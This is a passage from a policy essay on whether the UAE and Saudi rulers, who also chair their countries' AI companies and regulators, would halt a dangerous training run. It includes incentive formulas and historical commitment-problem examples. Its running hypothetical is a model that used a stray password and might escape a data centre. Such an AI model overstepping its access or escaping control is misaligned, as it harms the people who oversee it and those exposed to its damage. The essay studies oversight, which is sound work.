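The UAE's plan for AI agents in government shows how much rule by decree can do in seven months when the ruler wants something, and few elected governments could match it. On 23 April 2026 the cabinet announced that agents would deliver half of government services within two years, with Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president and the president's brother, in charge (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, 2026). By June the cabinet had approved teams to carry out the plan, and more than 400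 ministers and senior officials had met at a retreat in Abu Dhabi where the government introduced its first agents (The Media Line, *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*). On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). Two days later, Gokulan reported that 17 companies had joined (*UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

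The target came seven months before the strategy for meeting it, and it is unclear what counts towards the 50 per cent. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says the target is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple, widely used ones, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would be much harder. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC expects the redesign of government workflows to take several years. But the government sets the target, counts the services and announces the result, so it will probably reach 50 per cent by some definition.

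The incentives are more worrying. When he announced the target, the prime minister said the government would measure performance by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". Quality could include catching a dangerous system in time, but speed is much easier to measure. An official who switches off an agent for a month to investigate a strange log entry immediately falls behind on speed, and may never be able to show that the pause was justified.

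Data protection has moved much more slowly. The president issued the federal data law on 20 September 2021, and it required executive regulations, the detailed rules that make a law workable, within six months. BSA Law's *Data Protection in the UAE* (2024) notes that most of the law's 31 articles refer to these regulations. For example, companies must notify the regulator of a data breach, but the regulations are supposed to set the deadline. Companies have six months from the date of the regulations to comply. Eduverse found no regulations on the government's legislation portal on 20 September 2026, five years after the law was issued. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) describes the law as in force but not yet enforced.

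Part of this delay is probably ordinary administration. The UAE issued a competition law in 2023 but its executive regulations only in 2026, according to Mondaq's *UAE Competition Law*. The regulations for a 2024 traffic law also came out in 2026 and take effect in January 2027. They cover details as small as the number of vehicles a resident may license (five) and the lights on an electric scooter, according to WAM's *New traffic regulations in UAE to take effect on January 1, 2027* (2026). Officials have to work out such details whether or not there is a parliament.

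A rule on halting AI training would need the same kind of work. Someone would have to define an escape, decide which logs companies must keep and hire people who can read them. If two or three years is normal for competition and traffic rules, a long wait for the details might well follow the president's quick resolution in the test case. But the details of the data law have now taken longer than either of those, and it is the one that could restrict what AI developers do with people's data, so the delay looks like reluctance as well as a backlog.

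Saudi Arabia's data law began similarly but was eventually enforced in full. The king issued it in September 2021, and it was due to take effect on 23 March 2022. The day before, SDAIA postponed full enforcement for a year. The government then amended the law, easing limits on sending data abroad that businesses had complained about. The new version took effect in September 2023, and companies had another year to comply, so full enforcement began three years after the original decree. A sympathetic reading is that the government listened to objections and fixed a badly drafted law before enforcing it, as elected governments also do. But SDAIA, which postponed the law, is also the body that an engineer at Humain would have to call.

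### Restrictions that came quickly

The UAE once took only days to restrict a technology it wanted. On 17 January 2022 Houthi forces in Yemen attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people. Five days later the interior ministry grounded private drones across the country, although the government had been courting the drone industry for years. This is a strong example for defenders of rule by decree. Unlike in the test case, however, the danger was already obvious to everyone, and the ban mainly affected hobbyists, since companies could apply for exemptions for commercial work.

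More recently, on 18 June 2026, the cabinet announced a ban on social media accounts for children under 15 and gave platforms up to 12 months to comply. Parents cannot consent to an exception. Regulators can warn a platform that disobeys, penalise it, or block it partly or completely, according to *UAE becomes 1st Arab country to restrict social media use for children* (Sio, 2026). The cabinet provided for these sanctions in the decision itself, which shows that it can write penalties quickly when it wants them and that the Emirati legal system does not explain their absence from the data law. The cabinet may find it easier to write penalties when the companies are mostly foreign.

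A Saudi equivalent is harder to find. Democracies have also moved fast in both kinds of case. Australia's parliament passed a social media ban for under-16s in about a week in November 2024, with a year for platforms to comply. In March 2023 Italy's data regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a leak at the company, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The regulator needed no new law because it already had the power to act and staff whose job was to use it. For a quick halt, having both probably matters more than how fast a country can legislate.

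### How long elected governments take

The European Union is the usual example of slowness, and it partly deserves that reputation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Lawmakers were still negotiating it when ChatGPT came out, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text not designed for them. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

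American states have been faster. The table compares their laws, and a voluntary federal accord, with the Gulf rules described above.

| Rule | First public text | Full enforcement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
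| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | Early 2025 | August 2025 | Do not offer AI as a therapist |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | Internal controls and an outside auditor, as a voluntary promise |
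| UAE data law | September 2021 | Not yet | Protect personal data |
| Saudi data law | September 2021 | September 2024 | Protect personal data |
| UAE social media rule | June 2026 | By June 2027 | Keep out children under 15 |

The dates make the Gulf states look somewhat faster than they are. The democracies' timelines are counted from when the public first sees a proposal, but the Gulf timelines are counted from when the government issues a finished text, because much of the drafting happens in private. Even so, decree isn't clearly faster. California needed about a year, or about two counting from a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after heavy lobbying by technology companies. Defenders of decree have setbacks like that veto in mind when they complain about legislatures.

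None of these laws would deal well with the test case. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The model in the test case hurt no one and may not have deceived anyone, so its developer might not have to report it. The Illinois law doesn't cover training. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, but no authority can enforce it, so it has about the same legal force as Saudi Arabia's AI risk framework. A Saudi official could fairly ask why outsiders expect more from the Saudi government than the US government expects from OpenAI.

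European and Californian legislators have already imposed binding duties, backed by fines, on developers of frontier models, despite opposition from much of the industry. Neither Gulf state has clearly done this, unless Saudi Arabia has since adopted its draft Responsible AI Policy in a binding form.

### Lax enforcement and easy reversal

This fits Zhang's argument that authoritarian countries have laws on privacy and intellectual property but enforce them laxly, because developing AI often takes priority. She gives an example of the resulting advantage: Emirati firms could train models on anonymised health data from hospitals and state-backed industries, which would face many legal hurdles in the West. On this view, the ruler's control helps AI companies mainly because he can decide not to have such laws enforced against them.

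The UAE's data law fits her argument well. The competition and traffic laws fit it less well, since AI developers gained nothing from those delays. Her examples also concern privacy and copyright, where lax enforcement benefits companies and harms other people. A dangerous model might harm the ruler or his country, so he could have good reason to be stricter about it, as the drone ban suggests. But companies and officials would have little practice with strict rules. An AI company that has never had to show an inspector its data records will probably not have its training logs in order in an emergency.

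In *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, Toukan (2025) expects Washington to put little pressure on the Gulf to use AI responsibly, and warns that safeguards there may end up "deprioritized, feigned, or co-opted".

Even a ruler who means to enforce a strict rule can change his mind and drop it as quickly as he made it. SDAIA's postponement of the data law came close to this. The same thing happens in democracies when one person makes the rule. President Biden signed an executive order in 2023 that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The EU, by contrast, took about eight months to postpone its high-risk rules, because the Commission had to publish a proposal and member states and the European Parliament had to agree to it. That gave opponents time to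 object. The same slow procedure delayed the AI Act, and it now makes the rest of the Act harder to undo.

This matters for the test case because a halt rule has to hold even in the week when halting is most expensive. After the incident, the company's chairman will want an exemption. Under a statute, he would have to get a legislature to change the law, or persuade a regulator to ignore it and risk a scandal. Under a decree, he has to persuade only the ruler, who may also want the model finished on time. The ruler could make this harder by decreeing in advance that no exemption takes effect until 30 days after its publication. He could cancel that decree too, and probably no court would stop him, but he would have to do it publicly while the machines were still off.

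## When the overseer also owns the company

In Abu Dhabi, the chairman who would ask for that exemption is the ruler's brother. In Saudi Arabia, he is the crown prince, who would also decide whether to grant it. In both places, a few men chair the companies that build AI, the funds that invest in it and the bodies that make policy for it, so anyone with the power to order a halt would probably lose something by doing so.

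### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is a younger brother of the Emirati president. According to Outlook India's profile *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, he became national security adviser by federal decree in 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023. He still held both posts in October 2026, when The National's *Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council meets* (2026) reported on a meeting he chaired.

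Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a meeting of Abu Dhabi's AI council, which an official report, WAM's *In presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs* (2026), describes as the emirate's "supreme authority" for AI projects, investments and research. Thirteen days later he chaired the board of MGX, the emirate's AI investment fund (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026)). On 26 November he chaired the board of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund, according to a report in the newspaper Al-Ittihad, *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد* (2026).

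The evidence that he chairs G42 is a year older and comes from the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, an account of the company's year-end board meeting in November 2025. Outlook India also lists him as G42's chair, but its list is partly out of date because it has him chairing ADQ, a state holding company that another fund took over in January 2026. He probably still chairs G42, since a new chair at the country's best-known AI company would have made news.

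G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is also a member of the AI council. Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, whose board he chairs, lists both titles on its page *Peng Xiao*, and WAM names him among the members at the October meeting. The agenda included progress on the UAE-US AI Campus, which G42 is building.

WAM names eleven people from the council at that meeting, and four of them were on G42's board in November 2025: Sheikh Tahnoon; Peng Xiao; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the council's secretary-general; and Jassem Al Zaabi, who runs Abu Dhabi's finance department. The same four were at MGX's board meeting in October. Another of the eleven, Sultan Al Jaber, runs ADNOC, the state oil company and a G42 customer.

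Abu Dhabi's council decides policy for the emirate, and one of its members heads the company that would lose most from a strict policy. There are innocent reasons for this. Abu Dhabi is small, few people there know how to build a data centre, and governments everywhere ask industry for advice. The AI safety board that the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024 included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, but it could only advise.

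Two people outside this circle could still act. The president, as ruler of Abu Dhabi, can overrule his brother. Omar Al Olama chairs the federal AI and Data Authority and has no known post at G42, but he is a minister of state and would be asking to shut down a company that the president's brother runs.

### The crown prince's posts

Saudi Arabia has concentrated these posts further. King Salman reappointed the cabinet in August 2026, as Saudi law requires at least every four years, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as its chairman (The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026)). The crown prince also chairs SDAIA, the agency that promotes and supervises AI. The Saudi Press Agency gave him that title when it announced a summit for September 2026, and Qazinform's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth UNESCO Global Forum* carried the wording.

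Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was chairman of PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, according to a February 2025 version of PIF's *Our Leadership*. Three months later he launched Humain and said he would chair it, according to Arabian Business' *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN to develop AI ecosystem*.

On 1 November 2026 the state oil company, Aramco, completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain for about $2.6 billion in cash plus its own AI and computing assets, leaving PIF with 51 per cent (Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*). Aramco may have gained seats on the board, but PIF presumably still chooses the chairman. The Saudi state owns nearly all of Aramco, so Aramco is not an outside owner in any useful sense.

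The dates in brackets show when the latest evidence for each post comes from.

| Role | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs the main AI policy body | Sheikh Tahnoon (October 2026) | Crown Prince Mohammed (September 2026) |
| Chairs the main AI company | Sheikh Tahnoon (November 2025) | Crown Prince Mohammed (May 2025) |
| Chairs the main state investor in AI | Sheikh Tahnoon (October 2026) | Crown Prince Mohammed (February 2025) |
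| Leads on national security | Sheikh Tahnoon, as adviser (October 2026) | Crown Prince Mohammed, as prime minister (August 2026) |
| Can overrule him | The president, his brother | The king, his father |

Suppose the test case happens at Humain, and an engineer who doesn't trust her managers reports the incident to SDAIA. If SDAIA's staff take it seriously, they will send it up to their chairman, the crown prince, who also chairs Humain. If she goes to Humain's owner or the prime minister's office instead, her report reaches the same man. He may well do the right thing, but every official along the way answers to him and knows that he launched the company himself.

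### What the two states have invested

MGX has bought stakes in three of the leading American AI developers. By February 2026 it had co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic and joined a $20 billion round at xAI, which then merged with SpaceX (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026)). By May it had also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026)). It later joined another Anthropic round that valued the company at $965 billion.

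The size of these stakes is mostly unknown. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October, and EnterpriseAM reports that the filing shows no Gulf investor with 5 per cent or more. Smaller stakes did not have to be disclosed, and at the $965 billion valuation, even 1 per cent of Anthropic would be worth almost $10 billion.

Saudi Arabia has made a similar but smaller investment. Humain put $3 billion into xAI and now holds SpaceX shares instead, according to Zawya's *هيوماين" تستثمر 3 مليار ات دولار في "xAI*, which reproduces the company's statement. Humain and xAI had already agreed to develop more than 500 MW of data centres in the kingdom and to offer xAI's Grok models there.

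This would matter if the model belonged to OpenAI, but it doesn't bear directly on the test case, in which the state's own company is training its own model. Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's landlord at Stargate UAE and, through MGX, a shareholder. It also became a much bigger customer on 2 November 2026, when ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and OpenAI while Sam Altman was in Abu Dhabi for an oil conference (CNA's *Abu Dhabi's ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI*).

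Under that agreement ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents, mainly to plan the development of whole oilfields and to estimate the value of oil still in the ground by continuously forecasting supply, demand and prices (Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*). ADNOC expects the planning to take hours instead of months, and says human experts will oversee the decisions that matter most. The models will run on machines inside the UAE with G42's support, and the partners did not disclose the price (TNOnline's *Estatal de petróleo dos Emirados Árabes faz parceria com OpenAI*). On the same day OpenAI agreed to work with Mubadala, another sovereign fund, on investment analysis, and with the Abu Dhabi government on putting rules and procedures into a form AI can process (UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

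An order to halt a training run wouldn't stop ADNOC's planning software unless the two shared machines, but an order to shut down OpenAI's service in Abu Dhabi would disrupt the oil company, delay the government's own projects and perhaps lower the value of MGX's shares. MGX's board discussed selling some of its holdings at its October meeting, with OpenAI and Anthropic both preparing to list, and it would not want a safety scandal in the weeks before a sale.

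### Why a security service might want the model to keep running

Both states also have a security interest in AI, and their use of surveillance tools suggests that it is a strong one.

In January 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack activists, journalists and foreign officials in an operation called Project Raven. Three former operatives later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges over hacking work for an Emirati company. In December 2019 The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations and movements. One of the app's creators denied this. The Associated Press reported that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder.

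Governments in both countries have also used Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to states, according to SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut. The targets it names include Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender who is now in prison, and people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul in 2018. SMEX campaigns on these issues and used only public information, and both governments have denied such allegations. In one Emirati case, however, the High Court in London found in 2021 that agents of the ruler of Dubai, or of the state, had more likely than not used Pegasus on his former wife and her lawyers during a custody dispute. The ruler, who denied it, is also the UAE prime minister who approved the AI and Data Authority.

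This is mainly evidence of motive. It suggests that some people near the top of both states highly value tools for hacking other people's devices and have been willing to risk a scandal to use them. It doesn't show that either government would want a dangerous model, and several democracies have bought Pegasus too.

The board King Salman set for SDAIA in 2019 included the interior minister and the heads of intelligence and state security, according to Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management*. In July 2026 the UAE and the United States agreed to set up a joint task force of about 20 staff in Abu Dhabi to speed up the development of AI for military use, The National reported.

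This makes the test case harder. A safety inspector would see the model's use of a stray password as a reason to stop, but someone responsible for national security, in any country, may see a promising ability that needs a little more control. In Abu Dhabi, the company's chairman is also responsible for national security, so he would have to weigh both views and the launch date.

### Working out the incentive

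The simple version of the ruler's choice, pH + qR > C, counted only his own losses. To see what ownership changes, it helps to separate his losses from everyone else's. He halts the run if

d·pH + q·S > s·V + B.

The left-hand side is what he risks by carrying on:

- pH is now the expected harm to everybody, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage, and d is the share of it that falls on him.
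- q is still the chance of discovery, and S (the earlier R) is the outside penalty.

The right-hand side is what he gives up by halting:

- V is the total cost of the delay, and s is his share of that cost.
- B is the security value to him of continuing.

Here are some illustrative numbers. Let pH be $4 billion, which could mean a 1 per cent chance of $400 billion in damage around the world. Let V be $500 million, roughly twice the rent that idle chips would lose in the test case, to allow for late contracts and lost time. The ruler bears 10 per cent of the harm (d = 0.1) and, because the state owns the company, all of the delay cost (s = 1). He sees no security value in the model (B = 0), and the outside penalty S would be $1 billion. In billions of dollars, he halts if

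0.1 × 4 + q × 1 > 1 × 0.5 + 0,

which means that q has to be more than 0.1. If he thinks there is a better than 10 per cent chance of being found out, he stops the run. Otherwise he lets it continue. An overseer who counted all of the harm would compare $4 billion with $500 million and halt at once, whether or not anybody was watching.

Changing one or two numbers at a time gives very different answers:

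| Change | His share of the harm ($bn) | His cost of halting ($bn) | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | More than 10% |
| d falls to 5% | 0.2 | 0.5 | More than 30% |
| d rises to 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | None, he halts anyway |
| B rises to $0.3bn | 0.4 | 0.8 | More than 40% |
| B rises to $1bn | 0.4 | 1.5 | Even certain discovery is not enough |
| d rises to 20% and B to $0.5bn | 0.8 | 1.0 | More than 20% |
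| s falls to 50% | 0.4 | 0.25 | None, he halts anyway |

The last row shows the case against ownership. With these numbers, a ruler who bore less than 80 per cent of the delay cost would stop the run out of self-interest alone. At Humain the state bears nearly all of it. At G42 it bears somewhat less, since Microsoft holds a minority stake. But a halt could also hurt the state in ways that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as a missed national target, so s could even be above 1.

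Security value is the most troubling term. It can cancel out any realistic outside penalty, and in this test case it probably rises with the danger, because a security service would want the same ability that alarms the engineers. Outsiders can estimate the cost of leaving chips idle for three months, but they can't observe how much a security adviser thinks the model is worth.

A halt that lasts for months will also make partners ask questions, so the ruler may be embarrassed even if he behaves well. If that embarrassment costs him $200 million, he will halt only if the chance of discovery is at least 30 per cent, rather than 10. Foreign governments and customers could reduce this problem by punishing incidents less when the state stopped and reported them itself. Punishing every incident equally makes it more likely that the next one will stay secret.

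A private laboratory would do worse than the ruler on this test. Its owners also bear the whole cost of the delay, but they might bear only 1 per cent of the harm, compared with the ruler's 10, and would then need a 46 per cent chance of discovery. Every AI company has this problem, which is the usual reason for wanting a regulator that loses little when a launch is delayed. In both Gulf states, however, the people in charge of the overseer share the company's losses.

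### The stationary bandit

The best theoretical reply comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. His 1993 article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* explains why people would be better off under a warlord who stays than under bandits who pass through. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A bandit who settles down and keeps his rivals out can steal from the same people every year, so he gains more by taxing part of what they produce and protecting the rest. He may also pay for roads and courts, since he gets a share of the extra output. Olson called this an "encompassing interest", meaning that the ruler has such a large stake in the country's future that he looks after it for selfish reasons.

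In a 1996 paper, Olson and Martin McGuire worked out how far this goes. A ruler who takes a share of national income will spend on the public good until the last dollar raises that income by the inverse of his share. If he takes a third, he stops when the last dollar yields three, although the country would gain from more spending until the last dollar yielded one. The same reasoning applies to the halt decision. A ruler who bears a tenth of the harm and faces no outside penalty stops a system only if the expected harm is more than ten times the cost of stopping it. In the example, the harm is eight times the cost, so he keeps the system running.

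The ruler's decision then depends on d, and a defender of the two monarchies could argue that 10 per cent is too low. The value of d is the share of the damage that happens in the ruler's own country multiplied by the share of that domestic damage that he bears himself. If a fifth of the damage is domestic and he bears half of it, d is 10 per cent. If all of the damage is domestic and he still bears half, d is 50 per cent. His expected loss is then $2 billion, more than the $500 million cost of a delay, so he would halt without any pressure from abroad.

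Both rulers have reason to take domestic harm seriously. Their cities get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, which depend on computers. In 2012 a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Aramco, which now owns almost half of Humain. The Emirati drone ban of 2022 fits the theory well, because drones were a danger inside the country.

But Olson's theory about a bandit and his own villages fits frontier AI poorly, because a model that escapes from a data centre in Abu Dhabi can do its damage in Frankfurt or Manila, where the ruler collects no taxes. The theory gives outsiders good reason to expect the rulers to guard against accidents that would hurt Emiratis or Saudis, but much less reason to expect them to guard against harm elsewhere.

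Time horizons also favour the monarchies, up to a point. Crown Prince Mohammed is 41 and could rule for decades. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, is vice-chairman of the AI council and can expect to inherit whatever it builds. An American president has at most eight years in office and may care little about a disaster that happens after he leaves. Olson thought that a secure, hereditary succession would lengthen a ruler's horizon, but that a ruler who fears for his position will behave like a roving bandit. Neither dynasty looks close to falling, though Iranian strikes on Emirati data centres this year may have made the future feel less certain. The monarchies also have several AI deadlines coming soon. G42's exemption from chip licensing, for example, expires in April 2027.

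These states can also afford to wait. ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad, the fund that absorbed ADQ, together hold about $1.8 trillion, according to figures in The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026). A delay that cost $500 million would take less than 0.03 per cent of that. MGX's holdings may even make Abu Dhabi more careful, because a disaster that turned the public against AI would hurt every company in its portfolio. If a ruler this rich refuses a halt, money is a less likely reason than prestige, security or the fact that nobody told him the truth.

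### Owners can overrule managers

Ownership should at least help with the last of those. Humain's chairman runs the government, so a warning has to be passed on three times to reach him instead of the earlier four. With the same invented 80 per cent chance of success at each step, the chance that it reaches him rises from 41 to 51 per cent. A chairman can also demand the training logs without a warrant and dismiss a chief executive who hides them, whereas most regulators would have to fight the company's lawyers first.

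That advantage depends on his asking. According to The National, the Abu Dhabi council that sets policy for the big state companies leaves them to run their own daily business. An owner with as many other jobs as Sheikh Tahnoon has to do the same. He chairs at least four of the bodies described above and has a security portfolio during a war. Managers who know that the chairman wants the model by spring also have a reason to describe the password incident as a software fault, particularly if they have already fixed the password. Because he is also the most powerful man they will ever meet, the 80 per cent may be too high for such a company.

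Reputation is another reason for an owner-ruler to be careful. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who runs G42's international business, told Gulf News that the UAE's purpose is "to export intelligence responsibly as we have long exported energy". Countries that buy AI services from Abu Dhabi will want to trust it, and losing that trust is part of S. But a reputation protects outsiders only against things they might find out, so this argument supports a high S, not a high q.

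### Democracies own AI companies too

Elected governments are not neutral about AI either. In August 2025 the United States government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the chipmaker. The French state's investment bank holds shares in Mistral, France's leading AI developer. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so it also has a security interest in these companies. President Trump himself announced the original American Stargate project, in which MGX is an investor. Politicians also lose jobs, tax revenue and donations when a large AI company struggles. For an American president, s is well above zero, and B may be as large as it is in Abu Dhabi.

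In the United States, the people who decide whether to act against an AI company don't all answer to the same person. No American official chairs OpenAI. A California prosecutor who enforces the state's AI law doesn't work for the president or own the company, and winning a case might help her career. If the White House has reasons to look away, she may not share them. In Saudi Arabia, everyone with the power to act answers to one man, so if he decides against a halt, nobody else can order one. The UAE is in between because its seven emirates have separate rulers, but the other six rulers have no obvious way to stop a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

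Keeping overseers separate from owners helps less in practice in the United States than it sounds. No federal agency has a clear power to halt a training run, so overseers with separate motives often have no means to act on them. American law also exempts the president, whose family's cryptocurrency business has Emirati investors, from the rule that makes it a crime for most federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances.

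Both monarchies could adopt the part of that law that works. The crown prince could give up the chair of either SDAIA or Humain without losing much, but this would achieve little if he chose the new chairman and could dismiss him. Abu Dhabi could start with an easier step: Peng Xiao could leave the room whenever the AI council discusses G42, and the council could record that he left. The official report of the October meeting lists him as present and does not mention him leaving. Such reports rarely would, so he may have stepped out, but no published rule required him to.

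## Whether courts can hold a ruler to his own rules

Suppose Abu Dhabi did publish a rule that Peng Xiao must leave the room, and another that G42 may not resume training after an escape until an inspector gives signed permission. Both rules would bind Peng Xiao and his engineers, because the ruler could punish them, but would bind the ruler only if somebody could punish him. In most countries, people expect the courts to play a large part in that.

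### Why a strong ruler's promise is worth less

Economists call this the commitment problem. A ruler wants outsiders to take a risk on him, for example by lending him money, building a factory or sending him chips, so he promises to protect their interests. Once he has what he wanted, he would be better off breaking his promise, and a ruler strong enough to make any rule is also strong enough to cancel it. Outsiders can see this in advance, so they lend less or stay away, even if he is sincere. They would lend to a weaker ruler whom a parliament or a court could stop from cheating.

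*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses the example of seventeenth-century England. James I borrowed £111,891 in 1604–5, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 his son's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety. The common-law courts sometimes ruled against the Crown, but the king could dismiss judges at will, and the Stuart kings dismissed two chief justices for such rulings.

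A king who cheats his lenders will find it harder to borrow again, so reputation should have restrained the Stuarts. A simple calculation shows when it works. Suppose being trusted is worth b to a ruler every year, breaking his word once brings him G and ends the trust, and he values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. Keeping the promise pays if

b × δ ÷ (1 − δ) > G.

Suppose G is $500 million, the cost of delay used earlier for the test case, and b is $100 million a year. If δ is 0.9, the ruler's reputation is worth $900 million and he keeps his word. If δ falls to 0.8, it is worth $400 million and he breaks it. North and Weingast point out that rulers discount the future most heavily when their survival is at stake, above all in expensive wars, so reputation tends to fail when the promise matters most. A Gulf ruler who sincerely accepted a halt rule in a quiet year might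 change his mind when missiles are landing on his data centres.

After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament could audit his spending. He could no longer dismiss judges at will, since removing one required a criminal conviction or action by both houses. Within nine years, government borrowing had grown more than tenfold. Some of that growth occurred because the government wanted to borrow more during a war with France, but it also required lenders who were willing to lend, as they had not been under the Stuarts.

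The judges' new security would have meant little by itself. Parliament represented people with money to lose, and the English had removed two kings in forty years, so William III had reason to think they could remove a third. Copying only the clause on judicial independence does not give a country people who would defend its judges.

### Insiders who can punish a king

Those people need not sit in a parliament. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs supporters to fight off challengers and promises to reward them afterwards. If each supporter deals with him privately and never learns how he treats the others, he can cheat them one at a time, and few will trust him. If they meet regularly at a royal court, cheating one of them can cost him the loyalty of all. This threat makes him stronger because it lets him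 recruit more supporters.

Whether he stays honest depends on how often he needs them. Let R be his yearly revenue, W the total he pays his supporters, r his discount rate, λ the chance of a serious challenge in any year, and p the chance that loyal supporters defeat it. If he pays them, his position is worth

(R − W) ÷ (r + λ(1 − p)).

If he cheats, he keeps all the revenue but loses power to the next challenger, so his position is worth

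R ÷ (r + λ).

If R = 100, W = 30, r = 5 per cent and p = 90 per cent, and a challenge comes every 20 years on average, honesty is worth about 1,270 to the ruler and cheating 1,000, so he pays his supporters. If a challenge comes only once a century on average, his supporters will accept less because they seldom have to fight, and W falls to 18. Honesty is then worth about 1,610 and cheating 1,670, so he cheats. Olson thought that a secure ruler would look after his country better. In Myerson's model, a very secure ruler can also gain by breaking his promises to his supporters.

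*Investment Without Democracy* (Gehlbach and Keefer, 2007) finds something similar in ruling parties, whose members can see how the ruler treats other members and can rebel together if he robs them. The party has to be large enough to threaten him, but small enough that he would gain less by robbing it than he would lose in the revolt. The paper's main case is China, where Mao sent the Red Guards against his own officials. Deng Xiaoping abolished the Red Guards, introduced rules for promotion and let more officials see confidential news reports. Local officials then began to reinvest the profits of village enterprises, apparently confident that Beijing would not take them.

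Outsiders had much less protection. When the party wanted private capital in the 1990s, it let more outsiders go to court. Cases against government agencies rose from 9,934 in 1989 to 98,000 in 1998, and plaintiffs won 35 per cent of them over the period. This is an achievement for courts under one-party rule, but Gehlbach and Keefer attribute it to the leadership's interest in keeping investors, not to any power the judges had over the party.

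Growth statistics give this literature some support. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) find that, in the years up to 2010, average growth was 2.4 per cent a year in democracies and 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions, but only 1.37 per cent in autocracies where one person or a small elite held power. The gap doesn't appear with every measure of personal rule (Becker Friedman Institute summary), but when it does, it is mostly in the personal regimes.

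Hereditary monarchies are hard to place in that comparison. Knutsen and Fjelde (2013), in *Property rights in dictatorships*, found that these monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies, partly because a secure dynasty has a long horizon, as Olson argued, and partly because its members know who will be in charge. This is good evidence for the Gulf's defenders. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* suggests that single-party states have grown faster than monarchies, but a king can protect existing property even if his country doesn't grow quickly.

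Insiders who would punish a ruler for taking their money have less reason to punish him for breaking a halt rule, because letting a profitable training run continue usually makes them money. Myerson does allow that courtiers might enforce other obligations, even a written constitution, if they would take a breach as a sign that the ruler will cheat them next. Princes and ministers could come to view a halt rule that way, but it is hard to see why they would unless they feared AI themselves.

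### Do the ruling families count?

Both ruling families have removed a ruler within living memory. Senior Saudi princes, backed by the clergy, deposed King Saud in 1964. In 1966 Abu Dhabi's ruling family, with British help, replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed, the current president's father. For decades afterwards, different branches of the Saudi family ran different ministries and armed forces, so a king who mistreated one branch had reason to worry about the others.

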